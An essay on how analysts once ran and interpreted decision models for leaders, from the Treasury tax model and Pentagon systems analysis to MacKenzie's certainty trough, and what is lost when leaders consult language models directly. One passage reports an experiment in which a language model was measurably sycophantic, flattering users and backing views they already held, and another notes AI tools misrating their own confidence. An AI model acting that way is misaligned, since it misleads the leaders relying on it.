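# Loss of expert intermediaries between leaders and their decision models

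## Who used to run decision models for leaders, and what has changed

A decision model is a formal or computer model whose output people use to choose between courses of action. Governments use such models to estimate what a tax cut will cost, how fast an epidemic will spread or which of two weapons is better value for money. The Pentagon has compared weapons and forces this way since 1961, a practice called systems analysis, and US civilian agencies took it up from the late 1960s. For most of that time, the leaders who relied on the results could not have produced them. Specialists ran the models and explained the results to them. An intermediary is a person who runs or interprets a model for a decision-maker.

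A leader can now ask ChatGPT or a similar system a question and read the answer a few seconds later, without going through an intermediary. Removing intermediaries in this way is called disintermediation. It saves time and money. The worry is that it also removes a check, because intermediaries knew where a model was weak and could warn the leader before the leader relied on it too heavily.

### From data to decision

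Six steps lead from the facts to a leader's choice: data, model, run, interpretation, briefing and decision. One example is the US Treasury's Personal Income Tax Model, which started from a snapshot of 50,000 tax returns, as King and Kraemer explain in *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process* (1992). The model adjusted the incomes and deductions on these returns to fit projections of the future population. A run then applied a proposed change in the law to the adjusted returns and estimated the new revenue and who would pay it. The Treasury's model went through nearly 1,500 runs in 1980, more than six every working day. Members of the administration or of Congress requested most of them, often to find out whether a bill would embarrass its sponsor, for example by creating a tax that cost more to administer than it raised. The politicians supplied the questions and made the decisions, and staff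 did the work in between.

In welfare policy, the chain of people between the model and the leader was longer. *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making* (Kraemer and King, 1986), an earlier study of federal agencies, examined MATH, a model that estimated the effects of welfare programmes on individual households. It reports that an agency had to spend two years training its staff before they could run MATH themselves. Agencies therefore often had the model run by staff at Mathematica Policy Research, the private firm that built it, or tried to hire people who already knew how to use it. The data came from surveys of US households, with old entries and missing answers. Analysts could test how much these weaknesses mattered by rerunning the model with different assumptions to see whether its conclusion held, a method called sensitivity analysis. They turned the output into tables of winners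 and losers by congressional district and added caveats about the results' limits and uncertainties. The person who knew about the gaps in the survey could easily work for a different organisation from the person who briefed the committee.

Some models were much easier to use. Subscribers praised the US economic model sold by Data Resources, Inc. for this, and the Congressional Budget Office reportedly spent over $1 million on the firm's services in 1980. The easier software reduced the work of agency analysts, but they were still the model's regular users in government, and politicians did not run it themselves.

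In Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic, modelling results passed through two committees before reaching ministers. Several academic groups ran their own models of the epidemic. The secretariat of SPI-M-O, the government's advisory group on epidemic modelling, drafted a consensus document from their results, and each contributing group approved it, according to a modelling centre's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The document then went to SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises ministers in emergencies. For example, the SPI-M-O (2020) statement dated 21 October, which estimated how fast infections were growing, was put to SAGE the next day.

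*The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government analysis, now divides responsibility among four roles. A commissioner asks the question and accepts the answer, an analyst designs and does the work, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person may hold several roles when the analysis is quick or simple, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. When delivering the results, the analyst "shall" describe any limits on their use, a word the guidance reserves for mandatory duties. The commissioner "should" understand and apply those limits, which is only a recommendation, to be followed or else explained.

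### Asking a language model

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. The well-known models listed by Small Wars Journal (2026), an online military publication, include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, which is offered on the social network X. The journal also notes that Gemini is part of GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's suite of AI tools.

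Leaders no longer need a specialist to run a model for them, because they can question a language model in ordinary language. People used to instruct computers in programming languages, as a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre points out, so somebody had to know the language. Now a leader who wonders whether sanctions would work can simply type the question. The reply arrives as finished prose, so the run, the interpretation and the briefing happen in one exchange. If the leader then acts on the reply, the language model has served as a decision model, whether or not anyone designed it for that use. Specialists gathered its data and built it, but they work for the company that trained it and have never heard the leader's question. Heads of government reportedly already consult chatbots in this way.

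### Over-trust and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in the journal *Human Factors*, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent (human or machine) will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so people can trust a machine without using it, or use it without much trust. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do, and "overtrust" for trust that exceeds its capabilities.

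Putting calibration and over-trust into numbers helps with decisions. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Over-trust is relying on a source more than its accuracy on the question at hand justifies.

Suppose a minister takes 100 forecasts from a model and feels 90% sure of each one, but only 70 turn out right. The minister is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Now suppose each forecast supports a project that gains £1 million if the forecast is right and loses £4 million if it is wrong. The minister approves all 100 projects, which is sensible on the minister's own estimate, because at 90% accuracy they would gain £50 million in total (90 × 1 − 10 × 4). At 70% accuracy, they lose £50 million (70 × 1 − 30 × 4).

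Too little trust also costs money. A minister who is only 50% sure of forecasts that are right 90% of the time will turn down the same projects and forgo the £50 million. So an adviser who casts doubt on every result equally is a weak safeguard.

The minister needs to know where the errors lie. The 70 correct forecasts might consist of 63 out of 70 on familiar questions and 7 out of 30 on unfamiliar ones. Being 90% sure would then be right for the first group but far too confident for the second. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust tracks such differences in capability. An out-of-range question is one unlike those a model was built for or tested on. The Reagan administration's tax reforms raised such a question for the Treasury's tax model. King and Kraemer say that the model correctly forecast a fall in revenue, but that the reforms were so far from the conditions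 the model was based on that there was reason to doubt its forecasts anyway. An analyst who knew how the model worked could have explained this to a politician, who could not have learned it from the printed estimate.

### The argument in four premises

The case that disintermediation removes a check on over-trust rests on four premises:

1. People close to a model know its limits better than its users do.
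2. These people told leaders about the limits, and leaders trusted the model less as a result.
3. Direct use removes these people.
4. Nothing else does their work.

The argument needs all of them. Any one can fail while the other three stand, and different evidence bears on each.

**People close to a model know its limits better than its users do.** The best-known version of this idea is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", the claim that committed users of a technology doubt it less than either outsiders or the people who make the knowledge. But builders and analysts have their own reasons to believe in a model. Kraemer and King found that modellers had commercial and professional interests in selling their work, and that analysts were strongly committed to modelling, which made their jobs more stimulating and raised their standing. Agencies also spent little on finding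 out where the limits lay. After the big commercial models of the economy failed to predict the energy price changes of the early 1970s, no one made a concerted effort to measure how accurate each model was.

A fair test of whether builders and analysts know a model's weak points better than leaders do would ask all three groups to predict which questions it will get wrong, then score their predictions. If the builders did no better than the leaders, no knowledge would be lost when the intermediaries left. Intermediaries might also have this advantage with a tax model but not with a language model in a leader's office, where an aide who types in the leader's question may know no more about the system's weak points than the leader does.

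Kraemer and King give grounds to doubt both that analysts told leaders about a model's caveats and that leaders trusted the model less as a result. The politicians in their study wanted a single figure instead of a range, and wanted to know what will happen instead of what might. Some regarded qualifiers as contamination. An analyst who could not deliver something firmer risked being irrelevant, and so had a strong reason to leave the doubts out. Evidence against the two claims would include briefing papers in which caveats shrink on the way up to leaders, and leaders whose confidence stays the same after they hear the caveats.

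Low trust among leaders would not prove the premise either, because leaders had other reasons for distrust. In *Designing Models for Policy Purposes*, Perri (1981) reports growing discontent with models in Congress and the executive branch, partly because policymakers found them incomprehensible. Leaders could also learn a model's weaknesses from their opponents. King and Kraemer describe agencies that acquired their opponents' models in order to attack the results. Evidence for the premise has to connect a particular warning from an intermediary to a particular leader's lower reliance on a model.

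**Direct use removes these people.** A leader may consult a language model and still call in the staff, or have the staff question it. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hypothetical president with a custom-built model but says that data leaks and malware, among other things, rule out turning to ChatGPT for strategic advice. A president's own system would presumably come with staff to maintain it. *Models in the Policy Process*, an early-1980s article in the journal *Interfaces*, predicted the opposite of removal for user-friendly systems, which it expected to bring analysts and policymakers closer together and make policy analysts more sought after. The premise that direct use removes analysts would fail if staff numbers, meeting records and leaders' own accounts showed analysts as involved as before in decisions where leaders also used a language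 model. Evidence that leaders have such systems on their phones would reveal little about whether they also consulted analysts.

Other safeguards might do the work of the experts who used to run decision models for leaders. A language model can include caveats in its answers, other advisers can object, and a leader may learn from repeated use where the answers go wrong. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop where technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options, the experts immediately wanted to know more about the system behind it and to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think that hands-on experience can teach users a system's limits.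 But the participants were experts discussing a system that did not exist, and the same discussions raised the opposite danger, that officials with too much confidence in an AI system would converge on its view and stop arguing.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides some evidence from ordinary users. It reports an experiment with 1,500 participants on problems such as dividing an investment portfolio and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning and later made a final decision, and the experiment measured how a conversation with a language model affected their choices. The model was measurably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter people and support the view they already held. Yet the standard version of the chat made choices less polarised on average. This is mildly surprising, since flattery might be expected to make people's choices more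 extreme, but a less polarised choice can still rest on too much confidence in the adviser. The premise would be refuted if leaders with only a language model proved as well calibrated as leaders with analysts on the same questions.

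## The certainty trough: who doubts a technology and who does not

MacKenzie arrived at the idea of the certainty trough by studying how anyone could know where a nuclear missile would land. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) drew on 140 interviews with guidance and navigation engineers, air force and navy officers, and officials, including former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Doubt about the missiles' accuracy was lowest among people who relied on the official figures and highest among supporters of rival weapons.

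### The curve and its three groups

MacKenzie drew this pattern as a curve. The vertical axis shows how uncertain people are about the technology. The horizontal axis shows how far they stand from the work of producing knowledge about it, and it has three labels instead of a scale:

- people who produce the knowledge, such as an engineer who analyses test flights
- people who are committed to the programme but only use the knowledge, such as a general who plans strikes with the official accuracy figures
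- people who are alienated from the programme or committed to a different technology, such as a senator who wants bombers instead

The line plots doubt, which starts fairly high on the left, dips in the middle and climbs again on the right. The name can be confusing, because certainty is greatest at the bottom of the trough.

MacKenzie (1998) put the idea in general terms in a five-page chapter, *The Certainty Trough*. He offered the curve as a better summary of several pieces of research than the expectation that the people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and people who know nothing about it are afraid of it. He called that expectation an oversimplification.

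Producing knowledge about a missile is different from building one. A technician can assemble rocket motors for twenty years without learning how far the warheads land from their targets. The left-hand group consists of people who know how the accuracy figure was produced. This distinction becomes important with language models.

### What the engineers knew about missile accuracy

An article in The New York Review of Books in November 1980 explained why official figures for missile accuracy were open to doubt. Officials said the Minuteman III, then the newest American land-based missile, had a "circular error probable" of 200 yards after a flight of some 6,000 miles, meaning that half the warheads should land in a circle with that radius. The air force tested its missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein lagoon in the Pacific. In a war, they would fly north over the Pole to the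 Soviet Union, and nobody had ever fired one along that route.

The route affects accuracy because of how the missile steers. Instruments on board sense its movements, and a computer compares them with the planned path and corrects any difference. These instruments cannot distinguish the pull of gravity from the missile's own motion. Gravity varies slightly from place to place because the Earth is not a perfect sphere and its density is uneven. If the pull along the route differs from the values in the computer, the missile corrects for a movement it never made and steers off course. Once the rockets burn out, the missile cannot correct its path. The warhead coasts through space and then falls through 120 to 240 miles of atmosphere, where winds and changes in air density deflect it.

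Errors of this kind produce a bias, so the whole scatter of shots is centred on the wrong place. The physicist Richard Garwin, a former presidential science adviser, described how engineers corrected for bias on the test range by firing, measuring the miss and adjusting the instruments until the shots landed in the right area. When they changed the missile or the range, the bias changed too, and Garwin said that nobody had ever been able to calculate it in advance. A correction that worked for Kwajalein might therefore be wrong for Siberia.

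A rough calculation shows how much an uncorrected bias could matter. According to official figures, two Minuteman III warheads had a 91% chance of destroying a missile silo. That implies a 70% chance for each warhead, since the probability of both failing would then be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Some experts estimated that a strong jet stream alone could push a warhead 1,065 feet off target. If the engineers had made no allowance for the wind, and the shots scattered in a bell curve around a point 1,065 feet from the silo, each warhead's chance of success would fall to about 20%, and the pair's to about 36%. Engineers can allow for some of the wind, but a remaining bias of 600 feet would still cut the pair's chance to about 73%. A planner who saw only the 91% could not have known this, because the engineers had already corrected for the bias on the test range.

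Garwin was a well-informed critic but did not work on missile guidance, so his doubts are only indirect evidence of what the engineers thought. Scientists in the field, however, conceded that they could not predict the gravity errors precisely. One proposed remedy was an instrument to measure gravity during flight, but even scientists closely involved in developing it doubted that anyone could make one small and sturdy enough to use.

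### What managers and critics believed

Colonel Alan MacLaren, who worked in the office responsible for strategic missiles, replied to Garwin for the Pentagon. He accepted that gravity and the atmosphere had some effect but called them "unimportant if we have done our homework right". He was sure the missiles were accurate enough to destroy silos.

Managers could also be confident because their staff had told them that all was well. Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank took charge of the Minuteman programme in 1966 and was told in briefings that it had no problems. In January 1967, he admitted to a Pentagon meeting that about 40% of the new Minuteman II missiles were out of action, which turned out to be because their guidance systems had failed. The story comes from the memoir of Ernest Fitzgerald, an air force official who questioned him at the meeting. Somebody in the programme presumably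 knew about the broken missiles before Cruikshank did. The case concerns reliability rather than accuracy, but it shows how a manager can become more confident than the facts justify.

The best-known critic was Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, who wanted more spending on bombers. He made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a university reading group's blog post. Doubters of his generation had some evidence. Time's *Public Policy*, an article from the early years of the missile programme, counted 193 attempted launches of American satellites and of Atlas and Titan missiles since 1957, of which only 118 had fully succeeded.

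Later critics used the same uncertainty about whether the missiles would hit their targets to argue for quite different policies. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's list of these: manned bombers, larger warheads, radio guidance, and cancellation of the planned MX missile as part of a more dovish defence policy.

### Why each group lands where it does

Engineers doubt the figure because they know which judgements went into it. A test is evidence about war only to the extent that it resembles war, and somebody has to judge whether it is close enough. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, applied this point from MacKenzie's work to the American system for shooting down incoming missiles. In its flight tests, the defenders typically knew in advance what the target was, when it would come and from which direction. Most of the tests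 used either no decoys or ones that looked quite unlike the warhead. A hit proved that one missile could strike another in space, but people could still disagree about whether it proved anything about a surprise attack with good decoys.

Committed users receive the figure without these judgements, and they also need it to be right. The air force was competing with the navy, whose submarine missiles were not expected to hit anything smaller than a city, and accuracy was its best argument for keeping missiles on land. An air force officer who repeated Garwin's doubts in public would have helped the navy. The engineers had little reason to spread their doubts either. Loukissas reads MacKenzie as saying that engineers and managers both benefit from treating accuracy as a purely technical matter, because this protects the technology from political criticism.

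Opponents lose nothing if the figure is wrong, so they have good reason to ask how the engineers arrived at it. They may find real faults this way, but they may also doubt the figure without knowing anything about guidance.

The curve therefore places two kinds of doubt on one scale. An engineer who worries about gravity on the polar route has a specific doubt that measuring gravity there would resolve, while Goldwater doubted missiles in general. Only the engineer's kind of doubt helps a leader decide which of a model's answers to rely on.

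*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough* points out a similar problem with the horizontal axis, which mixes closeness to the evidence with political allegiance. Goldwater may have been no further from the test data than an air force general who had never looked at it, but the two men wanted to buy different weapons.

### How strong the evidence is

MacKenzie called his drawing schematic, and neither axis has units. The evidence for the curve is a historian's reading of interviews and documents, not all three groups' answers to the same question, such as how likely a warhead was to land within 600 feet of its target. This is good evidence that the pattern occurred in this programme and of why people held their views, but it doesn't show how deep the trough is or how often other technologies have one.

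It is also unclear who was right about the missiles. The curve records only how confident people were, and nobody has fired these missiles in a nuclear war, so there are no results to compare with that confidence. The engineers may have been properly cautious while others over-trusted the missiles, or the engineers may have worried too much about errors that would have turned out small.

Some people and programmes do not fit the curve. Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst who was running the Defense Department, told a Senate subcommittee in secret testimony in March 1974 that nobody could know how accurate the missiles would be in the real world. His place in the programme would put him in the trough, yet he stated the engineers' doubts as bluntly as Garwin did. The New York Review of Books also complained that opponents of plans to attack Soviet silos accepted the official accuracy figures,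 although the curve predicts that they would doubt them. Spinardi concludes from documents in the Nixon archives that hardly anyone in the government, the armed services or the company building the Safeguard missile defence system believed it would be effective. Their doubts were evidently not enough to stop the United States from deploying it. The system was declared operational in 1975, and Congress voted to shut it down within months.

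### Collins on distance

The left half of MacKenzie's curve resembles an earlier claim by the sociologist Harry Collins. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) examined how scientists decide whether an experiment has worked, using attempts to copy a new type of laser, the search for gravitational radiation and some experiments on the paranormal. The laser was the easy case, since a builder could see whether it fired. With gravitational radiation, scientists could not tell whether a detector worked unless they knew whether there was any radiation to detect, which was what they had built it to find out. Those involved in the dispute knew that they had to settle it partly by judgement, but people who read about it later saw only the result. Collins described this as "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the further people are from a piece of research, the more certain it looks to them.

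*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes a case that fits Collins well. In the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a computer chip, VIPER, and set out to prove mathematically that the design was correct. *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip", and other coverage was just as confident. Computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, sharply criticised the claim of proof. The journalists, who had no stake in the chip and had done none of the mathematics, were more certain than the specialists. A businessman who had put much of his small firm's capital into VIPER sued the ministry when sales disappointed, but the firm failed before the case was heard.

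Collins argues that doubt keeps falling as people get further from the research, while MacKenzie argues that it rises again among distant people who have a reason to disbelieve. A leader who is new to a technology and has no stake in it does not clearly fit any of MacKenzie's three groups, but Collins would expect that leader to be impressed.

### When the producers are over-confident

Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, challenged the left-hand end of the curve, where producers are assumed to be the best judges of their own work. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. The modellers built general circulation models, which project by computer how greenhouse gases will change the climate. Lahsen found that the modellers were sometimes less able to see the faults in their models than some of the people who used them.

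Part of her evidence came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States. Meteorologists there, who wanted a chance to check the models, complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality" and ignored ideas from outside. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes this passage and another in which one group of modellers joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data disagreed with their model.

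The joke is weak evidence, and one reader of the blog replied that people who joke about getting rid of data are well aware of the uncertainty. The meteorologists' complaint is stronger evidence, although they had their own interest in gaining access to the models. A commenter posting under the name of Isaac Held, a leading climate modeller, replied that most modellers spend most of their time comparing models with observations, and that some oversell their research while others are too critical of it. This is compatible with Lahsen's finding, which is only that producers are sometimes the worse judges. Over-confidence among modellers also does not mean that their models are wrong. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, notes that early models predicted global warming and that several lines of physical evidence have since confirmed it.

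Lahsen also objected to the division between producers and users. A climate model combines code for the atmosphere, the oceans, the land and the ice, and different teams write the parts. A scientist who writes the code for clouds is a producer of that part and a user of the ocean code. Lahsen therefore called for replacing the single line with a picture that has several dimensions and can change over time. In it, the cloud scientist might have many doubts about the cloud code and few about the ocean code, and those doubts might change after a forecast went wrong.

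Her study bears on the case for intermediaries because it separates two kinds of knowledge that MacKenzie's left-hand group combines. The modellers knew how the model worked, but the meteorologists' knowledge of how the weather worked sometimes let them see errors that the modellers missed.

### Who produces a language model's answer

The groups were fairly easy to identify for the Treasury's tax model. The staff who ran it produced the estimates, the politicians behind a bill used them, and the bill's opponents had reason to attack them. But the staff did not belong wholly on the left of the curve. Kraemer and King found that analysts were strongly committed to modelling, which suggests that many of them were partly in the trough.

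Studies that apply MacKenzie's curve to language models are hard to find. The closest is Chaudhury's (2019) remark, in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, that MacKenzie's ideas about accuracy and military testing may apply to AI. Placing leaders, staff and developers on the curve is therefore inference.

A president who has ordered a whole government to use a language model is a committed user, and MacKenzie would expect few doubts. A president who regards the company behind the model as a political enemy is closer to Goldwater. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. It also separates trust in competence from trust in alignment, which roughly means trust that the assistant or developer will act as the user would want. A leader might think a language model is brilliant and its maker hostile,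 and a single scale of uncertainty cannot show both. A minister who tries a chatbot out of curiosity fits Collins's account better than MacKenzie's. Survey experiments on AI knowledge and trust test more directly how such people judge AI.

Developers also occupy different positions on the trough. A researcher who spends the day reading a language model's failed test answers resembles the guidance engineer, while a colleague who sells the system to governments is more like the missile officer defending his programme. The example of Lahsen's modellers suggests that even the researcher may sometimes miss the faults.

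Suppose a president asks a language model whether a hostile government would back down if it could no longer sell its oil. The developers know how they trained the model and how it scored on questions with known answers, but they cannot score it on this question because nobody knows the answer yet. Missile engineers faced a similar problem when they had years of test data from Kwajalein but a target in Siberia. The engineers, however, could name gravity and wind as sources of error and estimate how far each might push a warhead off course. The developers have no comparable list for an answer about oil sanctions.

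Other people know other things about the system. An aide who has asked it the same question in three ways and received three different answers has learned something about its reliability that the developers have not. A contractor who connected the system to government files knows which files it can search. The language model's own report of how sure it is may be unreliable. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* discusses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately.

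The person most likely to spot a mistake may be a regional specialist who has never trained a language model. They might know that the hostile government survived similar sanctions ten years ago by smuggling, and notice that the model's answer ignores this. Lahsen's meteorologists were in a similar position. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of programmers who write software by conversing with an AI system, offers some support from another field. The programmers mostly avoided over-trust because they reviewed and tested the code and knew enough to recognise faults. One often rejected suggestions that relied on non-existent software interfaces. However, the study used videos the programmers had made of their own work, and people may be more careful than usual on camera. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, whereas a president cannot test sanctions before imposing them.

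"Producer" therefore no longer refers to one group. Developers know how the system works, and subject specialists are better placed to judge whether its answer is right. The tax analyst had a good deal of both kinds of knowledge. A leader who uses a language model alone loses the specialist who would have read the answer and objected to it, but not the developers' advice, which the leader never had.

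## How defence analysts handled models for leaders

The Pentagon of the 1960s is a good test of whether analysts warned leaders about their models, because the people involved left detailed accounts. Its methods came largely from RAND, a research organisation in California that began as an adviser to the air force. When Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961, he hired RAND analysts to run the budget and compare weapons. One was the economist Alain Enthoven, who had joined RAND in 1956 and became assistant secretary for systems analysis in 1965, according to *Oral History Transcript* (Enthoven, 1968). His office estimated how many weapons the country needed and how good they had to be, given their mission and cost. The heads of the armed services mostly wanted "more of everything", as Time's *Too Little McNamara?* put it.

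### One study from question to memorandum

In 1964, air force general Glenn Kent ran a study of how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. He was working for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) describes the study from the first question to McNamara's response.

Enthoven's office had set up a group to "look at" 18 issues in nuclear strategy. Kent did not want to join, because nobody had said how the group would analyse any of them. He suggested combining several into one problem, which was how far the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack and how it should divide the money among the ways of doing so. The group's leader had no time for this, so Brown told Kent to do it himself. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) similarly advised that formulating the problem is crucial and that the question matters more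 than the model.

Kent's team measured success mainly by the percentage of the US population that would survive, but also by surviving manufacturing capacity. At high levels of spending, blast shelters in big cities saved at least as many people per dollar as missile defences did. The team left shelters out because they did not protect factories. Contractors for the civil defence agency kept challenging this decision.

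To build the model, a contractor used census data to draw circles on a map, each with a five-mile radius, roughly the distance at which a one-megaton bomb kills. He ranked the circles by population, and the top two were in Manhattan. In the model, the Soviets aimed each missile where it would destroy the most, and they could change their aim after seeing the American defences. The team then drew a curve of survivors against money spent for each of five kinds of protection: fallout shelters, missile defence, strikes on Soviet missiles, anti-submarine warfare and bomber defence.

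These curves flatten as spending rises, because the first billion dollars goes where it does the most good. The money is best divided when all five curves have the same slope. If the next billion would save a million people on shelters but only half a million on missile defence, the planner should move money to shelters until the next billion would save as many people in either programme. The team found the slopes by laying a ruler on the graphs.

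In one example, the Soviet force cost $37 billion, and keeping 70% of Americans alive would cost the United States $28 billion. This would include $12.8 billion for missile defence, $5.2 billion for shelters, about $6 billion for strikes on Soviet missiles, $3 billion for bomber defence and $1 billion for anti-submarine warfare. The United States would spend about 80 cents for every dollar the Soviets spent. Keeping 90% alive would raise this to $1.70 per Soviet dollar.

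Sensitivity analysis matters for this kind of result, which turned out to depend heavily on the exchange rate. The team had converted Soviet costs at the official rouble-dollar rate, and realised late that this made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When it assumed that missiles cost the Soviets about as much as they cost Americans, the ratio of American to Soviet spending needed for 70% of Americans to survive rose from 0.8 to about 2, and the ratio for 90% rose from 1.7 to probably 6. The published study had the old figures, but the charts the team showed McNamara had the new ones. A leader who read only the published study would have thought the United States could protect 70% of its people for less than the Soviets spent on attacking them.

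In a fortiori analysis, the analyst chooses assumptions that count against the option they favour. If that option still looks better, critics of the assumptions have less to argue about. Kent's team wanted the United States to plan for one warhead against each Soviet missile silo. Enthoven's planning figure was zero, because the United States would not strike first and most of the silos would be empty by the time American missiles arrived. The team showed that one warhead per silo was worthwhile even if only 20% of the silos still held a missile. Brown and Enthoven agreed to change the figure. Nobody had to settle exactly how many silos would be empty, as long as it was no more than 80%.

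The air force's representative, a general senior to Kent, wanted two warheads per silo and claimed that each had a 90% chance of destroying its target. The high figure undermined his case, because a second warhead helps only when the first fails. At 90%, the second would add 9 percentage points to the chance of destroying the target, compared with 24 at the 60% that Kent's team had assumed. The representative complained to Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, that Kent was "selling the Air Force down the river". LeMay opened a meeting on the charge by saying he intended to demote Kent to colonel, but he saw the flaw in the general's argument and dropped the matter. An analyst could evidently put his career at risk by reporting a number his service disliked.

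The results of such studies fed into a yearly "draft presidential memorandum", which set out strategy, forces and budgets. Enthoven wrote the part on nuclear forces, which was usually about 30 pages long. McNamara, Brown and the budget chief, Charles Hitch, went through it line by line. The service chiefs also reviewed it, and McNamara's staff took their comments seriously, but the chiefs had no veto. The memorandum could go through several versions. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1965), the one on strategic forces, has known drafts from July, October and November.

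McNamara concluded from Kent's charts that the United States would probably lose a race between defences and missiles, and that it should seek a treaty limiting defences. Even if 70% of Americans survived, he said, critics would point to some 60 million dead. Kent credits the study with turning the administration away from large spending on limiting damage. He was describing his own work more than four decades later, so he may overstate its effect.

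### How much destruction was enough

Enthoven's office also studied how many warheads the United States needed to deter a Soviet attack. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith published the figures in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises them. The table covers one-megaton warheads that would reach the Soviet Union after a Soviet first strike.

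| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads add only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage. Enthoven and Smith used these diminishing returns to argue against buying many more. But the curve flattens gradually, so it does not determine where to stop. McNamara set the stopping point at the ability to kill 20–25% of the population and destroy half of industry. A hundred warheads would already destroy more than half of industry, so the population target pushed the requirement towards 200. If McNamara had chosen 15% instead, 100 would have been enough.

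Enthoven and Smith said openly that the target was the judgement of the secretary, McNamara, which the president and Congress had accepted. The damage estimates in the table came from a model, though the table and the target look equally precise. McNamara used the same damage figures in his annual statements to Congress. In *Models, Data, and War* (1980), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, stressed that it was important for decision-makers to know whether an analysis rested on scientific fact or on quantified judgement.

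The planners also allowed for being wrong about the Soviets. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a Department of Defense draft memorandum for the president on missile defence, reported that the Soviet Union was deploying protected missiles faster than intelligence had forecast the year before. But the number was still within a "higher than expected" case, and the Pentagon had based its programme on that case instead of the forecast.

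### What analysts wrote about the limits of models

RAND analysts warned leaders about modelling in general. They wrote the lectures in *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964) mainly for decision-makers, and covered the weaknesses and possible abuses of analysis as well as its benefits. Quade's *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* distinguishes pitfalls that come with the problem, such as choosing a measure of success or handling things that can't be quantified, from those that come from the analyst, such as bias.

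James Schlesinger, the future defence secretary, doubted that the Pentagon's experience with systems analysis would carry over to the rest of government. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), he argued that the Defense Department's structure had made systems analysis relatively easy to introduce, and that civilian programmes were more political. The next year he gave Congress an insider's account of the abuses in a memorandum for a Senate subcommittee, *Planning, programming, budgeting, uses and abuses of analysis* (1968).

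According to the think tank NIPP (2024), he also complained that American analysts imagined a "rational" adversary who shared American values and habits. Kent's study included this kind of assumption, because its Soviet planners always aimed where a missile would destroy the most. If real Soviet generals had preferred to hit military headquarters in thinly populated areas, the study would have overestimated American deaths.

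General warnings like these can make a leader more cautious about all models, but they do not show which result is wrong. McNamara could not have learned from Quade's lectures that the published rouble figures were misleading. He needed someone who knew how the team had calculated them. Leaders also had little time to check results themselves. The preface to a survey of systems analysis by RAND (1968) quotes Henry Kissinger on the widening gap between sophisticated technical studies and the ability of overworked leaders to absorb them.

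*Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991), by a later RAND analyst, defines a bad model as one that people cannot adequately check against reality, or could check but haven't. Hodges considered the central models of combat "almost entirely unvalidated" and thought most would stay that way. He still identified six legitimate uses for such models, but complained that analysts had no theory of how to interpret the results.

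A fortiori analysis is one way to learn something from an unvalidated model. Suppose a combat model exaggerates how well enemy tanks perform, and the cheaper of two American forces still defeats them in the simulation. The analyst can then recommend the cheaper force without knowing how large the exaggeration is. But the analyst must know from some source other than the model that it errs in the enemy's favour.

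### Untested models in routine use

Other critics worried less about how to use unvalidated models than about how many the Pentagon relied on. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), John Stockfisch, writing for RAND in 1975, called for a major shift of talent from building models to basic empirical work, including realistic tests of equipment. A model of a tank battle, for example, needs figures for how often gunners hit moving targets under fire. If nobody has measured this, even a more elaborate model still relies on a guess.

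Brewer (1975), in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, faulted users for not knowing how the information in a model had been produced. He also faulted the experts who had produced it for taking no responsibility for it, out of "disinterest, contempt, and ignorance". If Brewer was right, the intermediaries were present but were not passing on what they knew. His remedies included better documentation and higher professional standards.

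In the early 1970s, GAO reviewed computer war games and found that many of the models needed improvement, including better data. According to GAO, the Defense Department estimated by 1980 that it was spending about a quarter of a billion dollars a year on quantitative studies. These studies helped to justify weapons that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

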